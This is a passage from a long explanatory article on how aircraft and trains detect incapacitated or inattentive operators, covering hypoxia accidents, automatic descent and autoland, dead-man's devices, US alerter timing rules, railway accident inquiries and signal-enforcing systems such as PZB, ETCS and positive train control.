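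The pilots had long enough to save the aircraft, but they never understood the alert they heard. Their last transmission ended 7 minutes and 43 seconds after the horn sounded, which is more than 90 times the five seconds that US rules allow for putting on a quick-donning mask. For nearly all of that time, the cabin altitude was probably below 22,000 feet, where the standard table of useful consciousness gives at least ten minutes.

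After the crew stopped responding, the autopilot kept flying the programmed route, as it did by default when it received no input. The aircraft reached Athens, passed over the airport without descending and entered a holding pattern. Controllers in Cyprus called it from 06:30 onwards, and an F-16 pilot later saw the first officer slumped over the controls, but nobody outside the aircraft could make it descend.

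The cabin crew would have expected a descent when the masks dropped. The airline had no procedure for them if the aircraft kept climbing, and the passenger masks supplied oxygen for only 12 minutes. The flight attendant who eventually reached the cockpit held a commercial pilot's licence and had probably stayed conscious by using a portable oxygen bottle. He sat down at the controls about a minute before the left engine stopped. The investigators were puzzled that he might not have tried sooner, but they could not tell whether he had because they had no recording of the earlier hours.

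### Two business jets and what remains unknown

The Helios accident is unusually well documented. Investigators know much less about what the pilots noticed in the two American accidents that people often mention alongside it.

The first was a Learjet 35, registration N47BA, which left Orlando for Dallas on 25 October 1999 with two pilots and four passengers. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Brief*, the first officer acknowledged a clearance to 39,000 feet as the aircraft climbed through 23,200. Her speech was normal, and the recording contains no sound of the cabin altitude warning. When a controller next called, 6 minutes and 20 seconds later, nobody answered. The aircraft flew on for nearly four hours, far off course and as high as 48,900 feet, until it ran out of fuel and crashed in South Dakota.

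The cockpit voice recorder captured the cabin altitude warning in the final half hour, and the wreckage showed that the valve supplying air to the cabin had closed before impact. From this the NTSB inferred that the cabin had lost pressure and that lack of oxygen had incapacitated the pilots. In a simulation of such a failure above 25,000 feet, the cabin altitude could reach 10,000 feet in about 30 seconds and 25,000 feet in about two and a half minutes, so the pilots might have had only two minutes between the warning and severe hypoxia.

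The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Final Report* (2023), a shorter account of the same accident, gives the cause as the crew's failure to receive oxygen after a loss of pressure "for undetermined reasons". Investigators found the oxygen bottle empty, although the captain had reported a normal reading before take-off. They also considered whether the pilots had noticed a pressure problem and followed the emergency checklist, closing the air valve but missing the step that turns on the backup supply. The aircraft had no system to turn on that supply automatically, and the NTSB later raised this with the FAA as a safety issue.

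The second aircraft was a Cessna Citation, registration N611VG, flying from Tennessee to Long Island on 4 June 2023 with one pilot and three passengers. The pilot answered a controller while climbing through 26,600 feet but did not answer about three minutes later. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the aircraft levelled off at 34,000 feet, passed over its destination and continued for almost another hour before it spiralled into the ground in Virginia. Shortly before the crash, fighter pilots saw one person slumped motionless in the cockpit.

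Two days before the flight, a mechanic had noted that the pilot's oxygen mask was missing and that the oxygen was at its minimum serviceable level, too low to reach the masks. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had corrected either problem. It concluded that loss of cabin pressure and hypoxia were the likely explanation, but could not determine why the pressure was lost or how quickly. Even if the pilot recognised the problem at once, he probably had no oxygen to use, and would have had to descend immediately.

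Neither accident is firm evidence that a crew failed to notice. But in both, the autopilot or the aircraft's own stability kept the plane flying for hours after the pilots could no longer act, as happened on the Helios flight.

### Aircraft that descend without the pilot

Descending can help even a pilot who is already unconscious. An accident report on the FAA's website describes a small jet that lost cabin pressure at about 43,000 feet. The pilot and his passengers passed out, and the jet fell uncontrolled. He regained consciousness at 7,000 feet and landed safely, though the fall and recovery had damaged both wings. An automatic descent is also meant to bring people down to thicker air, but under control.

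Some business jets and airliners can start an emergency descent by themselves when the cabin altitude gets too high. Other systems monitor the pilot instead. That suits the Cirrus SR22, a light aircraft without a pressurised cabin, whose turbocharged version can fly at up to 25,000 feet. Its occupants breathe extra oxygen at such heights, and a failure of that supply would not change the cabin pressure.

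Cirrus' *Hypoxia Detection and Automatic Descent* (2014), a supplement to the SR22's handbook, describes an optional system that works only when the autopilot is on and the aircraft is above 14,900 feet. Like a vigilance device on a train, it monitors the operator's activity, here by detecting presses and turns of the keys and knobs on the aircraft's electronic displays and controls. It starts warning the pilot if they touch none of these for an interval that depends on altitude and the time of useful consciousness.

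| Time since first prompt | Action if the pilot does not respond |
|---|---|
| 0 | Displays "ARE YOU ALERT?" |
| 1 min | Displays a hypoxia alert and sounds a double chime |
| 2 min | Displays an automatic descent warning and sounds a continuous tone |
| 3 min | Starts a descent to 14,000 ft at up to 185 knots |
| 4 min after reaching 14,000 ft | Descends to 12,500 ft and stays there |

Until the descent begins, the pilot can reset the system by pressing a key or turning a knob. Once it has begun, Cirrus says, the pilot can interrupt it only by disconnecting the autopilot. A confused pilot who presses buttons at random is therefore more likely to prevent the descent than to stop it after it has begun.

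Three minutes is a long wait at 25,000 feet, where the standard table allows only three to five minutes of useful consciousness, and the interval before the first prompt adds to the wait. The pilot may well be unable to act by the time the aircraft descends. But the descent no longer depends on the pilot's judgement, so what matters is how long the pilot can go without oxygen and still recover. Cirrus says the descent is meant to reach an altitude where recovery is more likely.

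If the pilot does not recover, someone or something else must land the aircraft. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes a Garmin system that can do this. Three aircraft types gained approval with it in 2020: the Piper M600, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet. After an automatic emergency descent, the system checks whether the pilot responds and, if not, takes over and lands. It can also take over if it detects erratic flying and the pilot does not respond, and a pilot in distress can turn it on manually.

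### Traffic, mountains and false alarms

An aircraft that descends without permission can create a new danger, because controllers may have placed another aircraft only 1,000 feet below it. The ground may also be too high. Dozens of peaks in Colorado rise above 14,000 feet, and many more rise above the 12,500 feet at which the SR22 finally levels off. None of the steps Cirrus lists adjusts the descent for mountains ahead.

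Designers have dealt with traffic in different ways. The SR22 keeps to its selected course or heading, so controllers can predict its path more easily. Some business jets turn off their route as they descend, to avoid aircraft below them on the same airway, though the turn may take them towards higher ground. Garmin's landing system broadcasts its planned actions on air traffic frequencies so that controllers and nearby pilots can keep clear.

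False alarms are likely because a healthy pilot on a quiet flight may have no reason to touch the controls for some time. The SR22's three minutes of increasingly insistent warnings give that pilot ample time to respond, but they also delay the descent if the pilot is unconscious. Over low ground, it is better to descend when nobody answers, because an unnecessary descent usually just uses some fuel and requires an explanation to controllers, whereas failing to descend can kill everyone on board. A fixed target altitude is much harder to justify over high mountains.

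The opposite error, treating an impaired pilot as alert, is harder to prevent. Pressing a key shows that someone is awake, but not that they understand their situation. The Helios captain was still talking on the radio nearly eight minutes after the horn, and a system that monitored only activity might have judged him fit to fly. If it had started the SR22's three-minute sequence when he stopped transmitting, the 737 would have begun to descend at 06:23:21, just 11 seconds before it reached its cruising altitude.

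A system triggered by the cabin altitude at which the passenger masks dropped would have acted about five and a half minutes before that last transmission ended. The captain would then have been conscious enough to disconnect the autopilot, and he might have done so if he still believed he had a cooling problem.

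## How train vigilance devices developed and how they time the driver

Railways had trains that braked automatically when the driver let go of the controls long before aircraft could descend automatically. The earliest equipment checked only that a hand or foot was in place. Engineers later added timers that required the driver to move at intervals. They then connected the timers to the ordinary controls, so a driver who was already using those controls did not have to do anything extra.

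### The dead-man's handle and the one-person cab

A steam locomotive needed a fireman to feed the boiler as well as a driver, so a second person was present if the driver collapsed. An electric train had no boiler, so one person could drive it, which saved a wage but left nobody in the cab to take over. In the early 1900s, electric railways, including underground lines in New York and London, addressed this risk with a dead-man's device, a handle that the driver had to hold down against a spring. If the driver let go, the spring raised the handle, which cut the power and applied the brakes.

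Train brakes made a dead-man's device simple to build. A pipe filled with compressed air runs the length of the train, and each vehicle's brakes come on when the pressure in the pipe falls. The device only has to open a valve and let the air out. The brakes also come on if a hose bursts or the train separates.

If the driver doesn't respond, the device therefore stops the train. This is usually safe because signals hold back the trains behind it, but it can be dangerous if, for example, the train is on fire in a tunnel. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the designers of automatic descent systems have to account for mountains and other traffic.

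A simple dead-man's handle also works quickly. It starts applying the brakes almost as soon as the driver lets go, without giving a warning or waiting for the driver to respond. Later devices that warn the driver first are slower in this one situation.

Its weakness is that a driver can become incapacitated without letting go. Many railways used a pedal, which left both hands free, but the weight of a slumped driver's leg can hold a pedal down, and a sleeping driver's foot may stay in place. A stiffer spring would push up a limp leg more reliably, but it would also tire a healthy driver, who might then wedge the pedal down.

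### Timers and the German Sifa

A timed vigilance device requires movement as well as pressure, so a slumped driver cannot keep the train running just by resting on the pedal. The German version is the *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or Sifa. Rail Cargo Group, an Austrian freight operator, explains in *safety driving circuit or the dead mans handle* that drivers keep a foot on the pedal and briefly release it every 30 seconds. In the usual modern version, a driver who fails to do this has about five seconds to respond before the train brakes.

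| Time since the driver last released the pedal | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 s | A light comes on |
| 32.5 s | A warning sounds |
| 35 s | The emergency brakes apply |

Releasing the pedal and pressing it again restarts the timer. If the driver's foot stays off the pedal, the device warns and then brakes within seconds, without waiting for the 30 seconds to end, so it still does the job of the older dead-man's pedal.

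Five seconds is enough for an alert driver because the response requires almost no thought. A pilot who hears a cabin altitude horn has to work out what it means and choose what to do, whereas a driver who sees the Sifa light only has to move a foot. But because the response is so easy, it is weak evidence that the driver is following the signals.

The Sifa's interval is the same at any speed, so a faster train travels farther before it ends. In 35 seconds, a train covers about 390 metres at 40 km/h and almost 1.6 kilometres at 160 km/h. Eisenbahnfreunde Berlin's *Safety drive circuit*, a page by German railway enthusiasts, describes the Sifa as a supplement to train control systems that act on the train from outside. The Sifa has no information about signals or other trains.

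The European Union's technical specification for locomotives and passenger trains, known as the LOC and PAS TSI, requires the train to warn the driver after a set time without action on any recognised control. Maintenance staff must be able to adjust this time between 5 and 60 seconds. The train must also warn a driver who keeps up a single action, such as holding down a pedal, beyond a set limit, which may not exceed 60 seconds. If the driver does not respond to the warning, the train must apply either its full service brake, the strongest ordinary braking, or its emergency brake. If the service brake fails to apply, the emergency brake must follow.

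Railway companies choose the time within that range and have to justify it. The choice matters on a fast line because a train at 200 km/h travels about 280 metres in 5 seconds and 3.3 kilometres in 60.

### Alerters and ordinary use of the controls

North American vigilance devices, called alerters, restart their timers when the driver (known there as the engineer) uses certain controls, such as the throttle or horn. These actions already show some activity, so a further prompt would only distract the driver. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail regulator, defines an alerter as equipment that monitors selected control activities. If the alerter detects no change within a set time, it starts a sequence of lights and sounds, then stops the train if the driver does not respond.

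The US rule on alerters for freight locomotives is section 229.140 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires a manual reset, typically a button, and lists six other operations that can restart the timer:

- moving the throttle
- moving the control for the dynamic brake, which slows the locomotive with its own motors
- using the horn
- using the bell
- moving the handle for the brakes of the whole train
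- pressing down the handle of the locomotive's separate brake, which releases that brake

At least three of the six must work at any time. According to the FRA, having several ways to reset an alerter requires the engineer to perform different actions, which makes it less likely that one repeated movement becomes a reflex. This is plausible for an engineer who uses several controls, but the manual reset is always available, so an engineer on a long, level stretch can keep pressing the same button. Herrmann's later *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01, Enforcement Guidance for requiring a manual reset* advises inspectors on when the timer should restart only after a manual reset, and refers specifically to the part of the rule about the horn.

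An alerter of this kind relies on use of the controls as a sign of attention, but that sign is not always reliable. Marinakos (1997), in *Effects of Control Automation on Operator Attention and Risk Probability*, compared driving a simulated high-speed train by hand, with cruise control and with a full autopilot. People detected emergencies best with the autopilot, and their vigilance declined least, even though they had the least to do with their hands. They also found reacting to an obstruction more stressful in that mode. This is one simulator study, and driving a real train for years may have different effects. But it suggests that an engineer may be watching the track closely without having touched the controls for a minute, and may miss something when busy with them.

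### Which American trains need an alerter

The FRA issued its alerter rule in April 2012, after an advisory group of railroads, unions and suppliers had failed to agree on all the details. The NTSB had repeatedly recommended alerters after collisions. Most freight locomotives already had them, and an older rule required them on passenger locomotives. From June 2013, new freight locomotives needed an alerter if they led trains at more than 25 mph. In January 2017, the requirement was extended to all leading locomotives operated above that speed.

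Two unions argued that alerters would also make slower trains safer. The FRA replied that many small railroads only move freight short distances at low speed, where an accident would do much less damage. This is partly right, since a train at 25 mph has about one-sixth of the energy it would have at 60. But slow freight trains can still kill people, and the FRA later cited a rear-end collision at Red Oak, Iowa, in which a train was moving at about 23 mph and two people died.

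The rules have changed little since then. FindLaw's copy of section 229.140, current as of January 2025, has the same timing formula and list of controls. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Expanding Certain Locomotive Wheel Set Diameter Variations* (2026) amends the same part of the regulations but deals only with wheels.

### One cycle at 60 mph

The US rule ties the timer to speed:

seconds until the alarm sounds = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

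At 60 mph this gives 40 seconds. Suppose the engineer of a freight train moves the throttle and then falls asleep.

| Time since the throttle moved | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The timer restarts |
| 35 s or earlier | A light comes on (required on newer locomotives) |
| 40 s | An alarm sounds |
| After a further delay | The brakes apply and stop the train |

If the engineer wakes before the brakes apply, pressing the reset button or using one of the working controls restarts the timer. The rule allows each alerter to differ from the formula by up to 10 seconds, so the alarm could sound 30 to 50 seconds after the throttle moved. Section 229.140 does not specify how long the alarm may continue before the brakes apply, so anyone calculating the full response time has to get that figure from the railroad or the manufacturer.

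The automatic stop is called a penalty brake application. It normally uses the full force of the ordinary brakes, which is gentler on a long freight train than an emergency application. To release the brakes afterwards on typical American freight equipment, the engineer has to close the throttle and move the train brake handle to a particular position, then back to release. The locomotive must then refill the brake system with air, which can take many minutes on a long train.

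### Two-thirds of a mile without a sign of activity

The formula looks like a limit on time, but it is really a limit on distance. A train at 60 mph covers a mile in 60 seconds, so in 40 seconds it covers two-thirds of a mile. At 30 mph the formula allows 80 seconds, and the train again covers two-thirds of a mile. The speed cancels out:

distance in miles = speed × (2,400 ÷ speed) ÷ 3,600 = 2/3

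The rule therefore lets a train travel about two-thirds of a mile, or just over a kilometre, without any sign that the engineer is active. A fixed interval like the German 30 seconds allows less distance below 80 mph and more above it, because the American formula also gives 30 seconds at that speed.

Because of the 10-second tolerance, this distance can range from half a mile to five-sixths of a mile at 60 mph, even with an alerter that complies with the rule.

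At very low speeds, a fixed distance allows too much time. Under the original version of the rule, a train at 10 mph could have gone four minutes without an alarm, and a train at 5 mph could have gone eight. The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large railroads, objected that its own standard set a maximum of about two minutes, and asked that more frequent alerts be allowed at any speed.

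In its *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012), published that December, the Federal Railroad Administration accepted the two-minute interval below 20 mph, with the same 10-second tolerance, but kept the formula for higher speeds. It noted that the railroads' arguments had concerned only the lower speeds. The change also meant that railroads had to modify fewer of the alerters they already owned. The formula gives exactly 120 seconds at 20 mph, so the two rules agree at that speed. Below it, a train travels a shorter distance during the interval, one-third of a mile at 10 mph.

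The FRA cited Red Oak as evidence that a few seconds can matter even at low speed, because the collision happened about seven seconds before the alerter would have activated. It acknowledged that neither its original formula nor the railroads' two-minute limit would have prevented the deaths. At 23 mph, a train travels only about 240 feet in seven seconds, and a freight train would also have needed room to stop.

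### How far the train travels before it stops

US rail safety campaigners commonly say that a freight train at 55 mph needs a mile or more to stop. The real distance depends on the train's weight, length and brakes and on the slope of the track. If one takes a mile at 55 mph as a starting point, a rough estimate for other speeds follows from the fact that stopping distance increases with the square of speed:

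stopping distance in miles ≈ (speed ÷ 55)²

The last column below adds this to the two-thirds of a mile, as if the brakes came on the moment the alarm sounded.

| Speed | Time to alarm | Distance to alarm | Stopping distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 120 s | 0.67 miles | 0.13 miles | 0.8 miles |
| 30 mph | 80 s | 0.67 miles | 0.30 miles | 1.0 miles |
| 45 mph | 53 s | 0.67 miles | 0.67 miles | 1.3 miles |
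| 60 mph | 40 s | 0.67 miles | 1.2 miles | 1.9 miles |
| 70 mph | 34 s | 0.67 miles | 1.6 miles | 2.3 miles |

Below about 45 mph, the train travels further while the alerter waits than while the brakes are stopping it. The estimated distances for low speeds are probably too short, because the simple formula leaves out the time air brakes take to act along a long train.

These distances limit what an alerter can prevent. Suppose a signal warns an engineer at 60 mph to stop 1.2 miles ahead, the shortest distance in which the train can stop. The engineer moves the throttle while passing the signal and then falls asleep. The train must start braking immediately to stop in time, so the time available is zero. The alarm sounds after 40 seconds, and if it continues for, say, 15 seconds before the brakes apply, the margin is minus 55 seconds. The train passes the point where it should have stopped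 at more than 50 mph and comes to rest about nine-tenths of a mile beyond it.

An alerter may still help in this example, because the alarm could wake the engineer, who would then brake a little earlier. It also prevents a train from running for many miles with nobody in control. But it cannot reliably stop a train before a particular signal. That requires equipment that uses the signal's location and the train's speed.

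### Choosing the interval

A long interval lets a train run further without an active driver, while a short one interrupts an attentive driver more often. Frequent prompts can also lead drivers to press the button by habit. The table shows the effect of three intervals on a freight train at 60 mph, with the same rough stopping distance as before. The number of prompts is calculated for a driver who uses no other controls.

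| Interval | Prompts an hour | Longest distance to alarm | Longest distance including braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 180 | 0.33 miles | 1.5 miles |
| 40 s | 90 | 0.67 miles | 1.9 miles |
| 80 s | 45 | 1.33 miles | 2.5 miles |

Halving the interval from 40 to 20 seconds doubles the number of prompts but shortens the longest total distance by only about a fifth, because the train still needs 1.2 miles to brake. The average benefit is smaller because a driver is equally likely to collapse at any point in the interval, so on average half of it remains. The shorter interval therefore brings the alarm forward by an average of 10 seconds, or about 880 feet at 60 mph.

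Because the American formula is based on distance, it also limits the number of prompts on a journey. An engineer who touches no other controls gets about 150 prompts in 100 miles, whether the train runs at 30 mph or 60. A German driver releases the Sifa pedal 120 times an hour, so a slow journey requires more releases than a fast one over the same route. At the shortest European setting of 5 seconds, a driver would have to show activity 720 times an hour, which would be tolerable only if ordinary driving supplied most of that activity.

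Psychologists have found that interruptions can restore attention, as the telephone message did in Mackworth's clock experiment. An alerter might have a similar effect, but that message came once in two hours, while an alerter's alarm can come every 40 seconds. A driver can learn to answer the alarm without looking up.

The best interval also depends on the railway. Where other equipment enforces the signals, the vigilance device mainly has to detect that a driver has collapsed, so a longer interval may be acceptable. Without such equipment, even a short interval leaves a gap in protection. Under US rules for the fastest class of passenger train, the railroad specifies how quickly the engineer must acknowledge the alerter, and the FRA approves the figure, according to CustomsMobile's *Alerters*, a copy of section 238.751. The rules also allow a train to run without an alerter where alternative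 technology, such as redundant automatic train control, provides equivalent safety.

### When the device itself fails

If a vigilance device fails unnoticed, an incapacitated driver may go undetected, so designers have to show that dangerous failures are very rare. In *Sicherheitsgerichtete Entwicklung und Sicherheitsnachweis eines bahntechnischen SIL3-Systems am Beispiel einer Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, Jordan Gandolfo (2025) develops a Sifa to safety integrity level 3, the second most demanding of the four levels for safety equipment.

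Section 229.140 also requires American crews to test the alerter before leaving the terminal where a journey begins, or before coupling the locomotive to the front of a group of locomotives. They let the timer run out and check that the brakes apply. This tests the whole sequence, whereas pressing the reset button would show only that the button works. The FRA has penalised railroads for running locomotives with broken alerters, even where no rule required an alerter.

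The federal rule that CustomsMobile reproduces lets a passenger train continue under certain conditions if its alerter or dead-man's control fails during a journey. One option is for the engineer to stay in constant communication with a second crew member until the next terminal. At the next terminal or daily inspection, whichever comes first, the railroad must repair the device or stop using that locomotive to lead the train.

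## Drivers who reset the alarm without attending, and trains that brake by themselves

A working vigilance device can still fail to stop a train whose driver is not paying attention. It detects a movement, or a weight on a control. From this the railway infers that the driver is in the cab, awake and following the signals, and each inference is weaker than the one before. Official inquiries into four accidents show how these inferences fail.

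### Pedals that a weight or a leg can hold down

On 8 February 1986, a Canadian National (CN) freight train passed stop signals near Hinton, Alberta, ran onto a single track and hit a passenger train. Twenty-three people died. *Commission of Inquiry Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986), by the judge who led the inquiry, found that the leading locomotive had only a dead-man's pedal. Engineers routinely disabled these pedals by putting a weight on them, and the crews, the unions, CN and the regulator had long known about it.

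The second locomotive had a better device, a type of alerter, but nobody was driving from that cab. Under an agreement with the engineers' union, CN put the locomotives with the most comfortable cabs in front, whichever device they had.

Foisy left open whether the pedal was disabled that day and whether the engineer, who was in poor health, had collapsed. He concluded that the better device would in all likelihood have prevented the collision. That conclusion is plausible if the engineer was unconscious, but less certain if he was drowsy and still able to press a button. The engineer had slept for at most three and a half hours before the trip, and the train had then climbed for about 100 minutes at around 20 mph, with almost nothing for the crew to do.

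A trainman in the leading cab and the conductor at the rear could also have stopped the train, but neither braked. The conductor was supposed to apply the emergency brake if he could not reach the cab by radio. All three men were short of sleep, so the trainman and conductor probably added less protection than two extra overseers normally would.

On 31 January 2003, the driver of a passenger train from Sydney probably collapsed shortly after leaving Waterfall station, in New South Wales, with the power fully on. The train overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing him and six passengers. *Waterfall*, by the NSW Ministry of Transport, explains how the pedal could stay in position without anyone disabling it. Drivers had to keep it in a central position, and pressing too hard or too lightly would apply the brakes. Setting the pedal took a force equal to the weight of 8.5 to 9.7 kg, but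 the pedal then released only when the force fell to between 4 and 5.5 kg. The weight of an incapacitated driver's leg could therefore hold the pedal in place even if it was too light to set it.

Investigators tested this with three police volunteers of the same height and weight as the driver, who weighed about 118 kilograms. When the volunteers pretended to be unconscious in a simulator with both feet on the pedal, the weight of their legs held it in place. In one cross-legged position, a single foot was enough. Tests on a real train confirmed the results.

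The railway had known of the problem for 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer eventually replied that, in theory, this could happen only with a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. The railway kept the pedal and continued to treat it as protection in case a driver collapsed.

Some people had also been defeating the pedal on purpose. Investigators looked under the driver's desk in 29 randomly chosen carriages, and all 29 had marks that matched a wedged pole, such as the stick of a signal flag. Maintenance staff may have made some of these marks. The railway's other safeguard was a guard at the rear who could apply the emergency brake, but the railway had not trained guards to recognise when a train was going too fast.

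### Losing awareness with a hand on the controls

A driver can also stop attending while sitting upright and holding the controls normally. Early on 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, came out of a tunnel and entered a 20 km/h curve at 73 km/h. It overturned, as it would have at any speed above 49 km/h, and seven passengers died. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) concluded in *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017) that the driver had most likely lost awareness for a time, possibly in a microsleep, a sleep lasting only seconds. He may then have been confused about where he was and which way he was going.

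The dead-man's device in the tram's main control lever worked when investigators tested it, but the driver had kept the lever pressed down. Maintenance staff now check that holding it down takes between 5.5 and 8.5 newtons, the weight of 560 to 870 grams. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch notes that the weight of an arm may sometimes be enough.

A similar lapse had killed four people in New York three years earlier. On 1 December 2013, a Metro-North passenger train took a 30 mph curve near Spuyten Duyvil station at 82 mph. The engineer told investigators he had felt "dazed and hypnotized" while looking at the track ahead, and doctors later found he had severe sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, the train's dead-man's device also worked when tested.

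The engineer was driving from a cab at the front of the first carriage, while the locomotive pushed from behind. The Federal Railroad Administration, in *Derailment of Metro-North Passenger Train 8808*, found that this cab had no alerter and that the rules did not require one. Press reports at the time said the rear locomotive had one, but it could not monitor an engineer seven carriages away.

Whether a timed device would have helped depends on how long each driver went without using the controls. On British main-line trains, the device waits 60 seconds before prompting the driver, then allows 5 seconds for a response. In *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*, Mok (2024) considers this far too long. The table applies those 65 seconds to three of the accidents, assuming the driver did not reset the device.

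| Accident | Time from last control action | Effect of a 65-second device |
|---|---|---|
| Sandilands | About 49 s to the point where the driver should have braked | None, because it would still be waiting |
| Waterfall | About 68 s to a signal near the crash site | Brakes about 3 s before the signal, probably too late |
| Spuyten Duyvil | 128 s to the start of the 30 mph limit | Brakes 63 s before the limit |

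Even this slow device would probably have prevented the derailment at Spuyten Duyvil, but a faster one would have been needed at Waterfall. A study for the official Waterfall inquiry concluded that the device already used on some of the state's other trains would have slowed the train enough to keep it upright. But the NSW Ministry of Transport warned that a train can reach an overturning speed in less time than the shortest vigilance cycle.

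The Sandilands figure is the most troubling. Drivers there had almost nothing to do for 49 seconds, longer than anywhere else on the tramway, so it was perhaps where they were most likely to lose awareness. But the stretch was too short for a 60-second timer to run out.

### Resetting by reflex

These calculations assume that an inattentive driver does not reset the device. Mok writes that drivers can trick or isolate the British equipment, and that resetting it can become "a routine gesture". Someone overseeing an AI agent might similarly approve its actions out of habit.

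Experimental evidence for this is limited. In a pilot study reported by the Federal Railroad Administration (2024), researchers used a locomotive simulator to test whether engineers become habituated to sounds in the cab, meaning that they respond less to an alarm because they hear it so often. The researchers did not observe habituation, but they ran only a short series of tests with a small number of engineers, so they could easily have missed an effect that takes months of real driving to develop.

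Habituation is also a different failure from resetting by reflex. The train soon brakes if a driver has stopped responding to the alarm, but it keeps going if the driver promptly presses the button every time without thinking. A driver who resets by reflex would count as fully responsive under the study's definition. A better test would record eye closure or brain activity at each reset, then check whether the driver noticed the next signal.

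Evidence from working drivers shows that many are tired, but it provides little information about how they reset alarms. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch sent a questionnaire to all 146 Croydon tram drivers, and 59 replied. Of these, 38 said they had felt fatigued while driving, and three mentioned falling asleep or having a microsleep. Drivers with strong feelings about fatigue may have been more likely to reply, but others may have been afraid to admit to sleeping at work.

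In April 2016, seven months before the accident, someone filmed another Croydon driver apparently asleep on a moving tram, though the driver denied it. The investigators thought it feasible that he had kept the lever pressed throughout, so a railway should not treat the absence of automatic braking as proof that its drivers are awake. The incident does not show that a sleeping driver can press a button in response to an alarm, which takes more effort than holding down a lever.

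### From acknowledging a signal to enforcing it

Another approach is to supervise the train instead of the driver, by checking whether it slows down or stops where it must.

Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds a horn when a train approaches a signal that requires caution, and brakes the train unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. Once the driver presses it, the system does nothing more, even if the train doesn't slow down. On a busy line, a driver may meet one caution signal after another, so pressing the button can easily become a habit. Mok reports that alertness and attention are factors in nearly half of the cases where British trains pass a stop signal. Britain later added a second system, which brakes trains that approach certain stop signals too fast or pass them.

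Germany's PZB (*Punktförmige Zugbeeinflussung*, or intermittent train control) combines acknowledgement with speed checks. It uses trackside magnets that are active when the signal is restrictive. These are the settings for the fastest class of passenger train.

| Position of the magnet | What the driver must do to avoid emergency braking |
|---|---|
| At the caution signal | Press a button within 4 s, then slow to 85 km/h within 23 s |
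| About 250 m before the stop signal | Pass at no more than 65 km/h, then slow to 45 km/h within about 150 m |
| At the stop signal | Stop before reaching it |

Under Germany's PZB system, a driver who presses the button by reflex gets past only the first check. If the train does not slow, it brakes automatically within seconds. PZB's weakness is that it receives information only at the magnets, so it cannot respond to a signal that changes while the train is between magnets.

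### The ETCS braking curve at 160 km/h

The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises the train continuously. Radio messages or beacons in the track give an onboard computer the distance the train may travel and the speed limits along the way. The computer displays these in the cab, which matters on fast lines. A French study cited by Marinakos found that drivers could not read lineside signals accurately above 220 km/h.

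The computer works backwards from the stopping point. It calculates how much room the brakes need, and therefore the last place at which braking can begin. Leaving out some smaller allowances, the formula is:

braking distance = speed × time for the brakes to build up + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 metres a second) needs about 1,370 metres to stop if its brakes take 3 seconds to build up and then slow it by 0.8 metres a second every second (44.4 × 3 + 44.4² ÷ 1.6). The ETCS specification adds four seconds for the driver to react, counted from when the train exceeds the permitted speed to when the system brakes. A warning sounds two seconds before the system brakes, and an earlier indication tells the driver that they will soon need to slow down.

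| Distance to stopping point | Time until automatic braking | Event if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,950 m | 13 s | Display indicates that braking is due soon |
| 1,550 m | 4 s | Permitted speed begins to fall below the train's speed |
| 1,460 m | 2 s | Warning sounds |
| 1,370 m | 0 s | Brakes apply automatically |
| 0 m | – | Train stops |

A real system would begin each step somewhat earlier, because it also allows for errors in the measured speed and position and for the time it takes to cut the power.

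ETCS allows a driver four seconds to notice a display, understand it and brake, which is a short time. Assuming such a fast response would be dangerous if safety depended on it, as safety does depend on the 17 seconds that aircraft manufacturers allow a crew after a loss of cabin pressure. But if a train driver takes ten seconds, the train brakes automatically and may arrive late. The four seconds are meant to let an attentive driver brake smoothly without the system stepping in.

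Like an American alerter, a Sifa can brake too late here. If the driver releases the pedal just as the first indication appears, presses it again and then falls asleep, the Sifa brakes 35 seconds later, 22 seconds too late to stop in time. The train passes the stopping point at about 140 km/h and comes to rest nearly a kilometre beyond it.

ETCS may calculate too short a braking distance if someone enters the wrong braking performance for the train or the rails are unusually slippery. Engineers therefore use cautious values, which make trains brake earlier than a skilled driver would and can reduce the number of trains a line can carry. ETCS also cannot stop a train for a fallen tree or a car on a crossing unless other equipment has detected it.

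Drivers may also pay less attention if they know the train will brake for them. The simulator experiment by Marinakos, in which people detected emergencies best with a full autopilot, gives some reassurance. He kept emergencies extremely rare to imitate long, uneventful journeys. To measure awareness, he froze the simulation and asked people what was going on. People using the autopilot generally knew more about their situation than those driving by hand or with cruise control, but they knew less about the train's speed. That may not matter while the automation controls the speed, but it could matter a great deal if the automation fails and the driver has to take over on the approach to a curve.

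### Positive train control in North America

In 1986, Foisy had called for Canada to develop and install equipment of this kind as quickly as possible. He wrote that systems that stop a train when its crew does not follow an order would make a collision like Hinton "virtually impossible". In the United States, Congress required a version called positive train control in 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The system brakes a train that is about to pass a stop signal, exceed a speed limit, enter a work zone without permission or run through a wrongly set switch. The railroads finished installing it on the lines the law covered at the end of 2020.

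Metro-North did not have positive train control at Spuyten Duyvil in 2013, but it could have protected the curve without it. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the railroad changed its existing signal circuits eight days after the derailment to enforce the 30 mph limit. It later did the same at five other critical curves and five movable bridges, and moved to install alerters in the cabs that lacked them. The speed of the first change suggests that the curve had been left unprotected mainly because nobody had treated it as a place where one lapse could kill people.

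Similarly, managers of the Croydon tramway had not identified overturning on a curve as a risk before the accident. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined more than 88,000 passages through the curve over almost two years and found only two at dangerous speeds, the accident and a near miss nine days earlier. Managers could not have told from 22 months without such an event how little protection there was if a driver failed to brake.

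### What vigilance devices still catch

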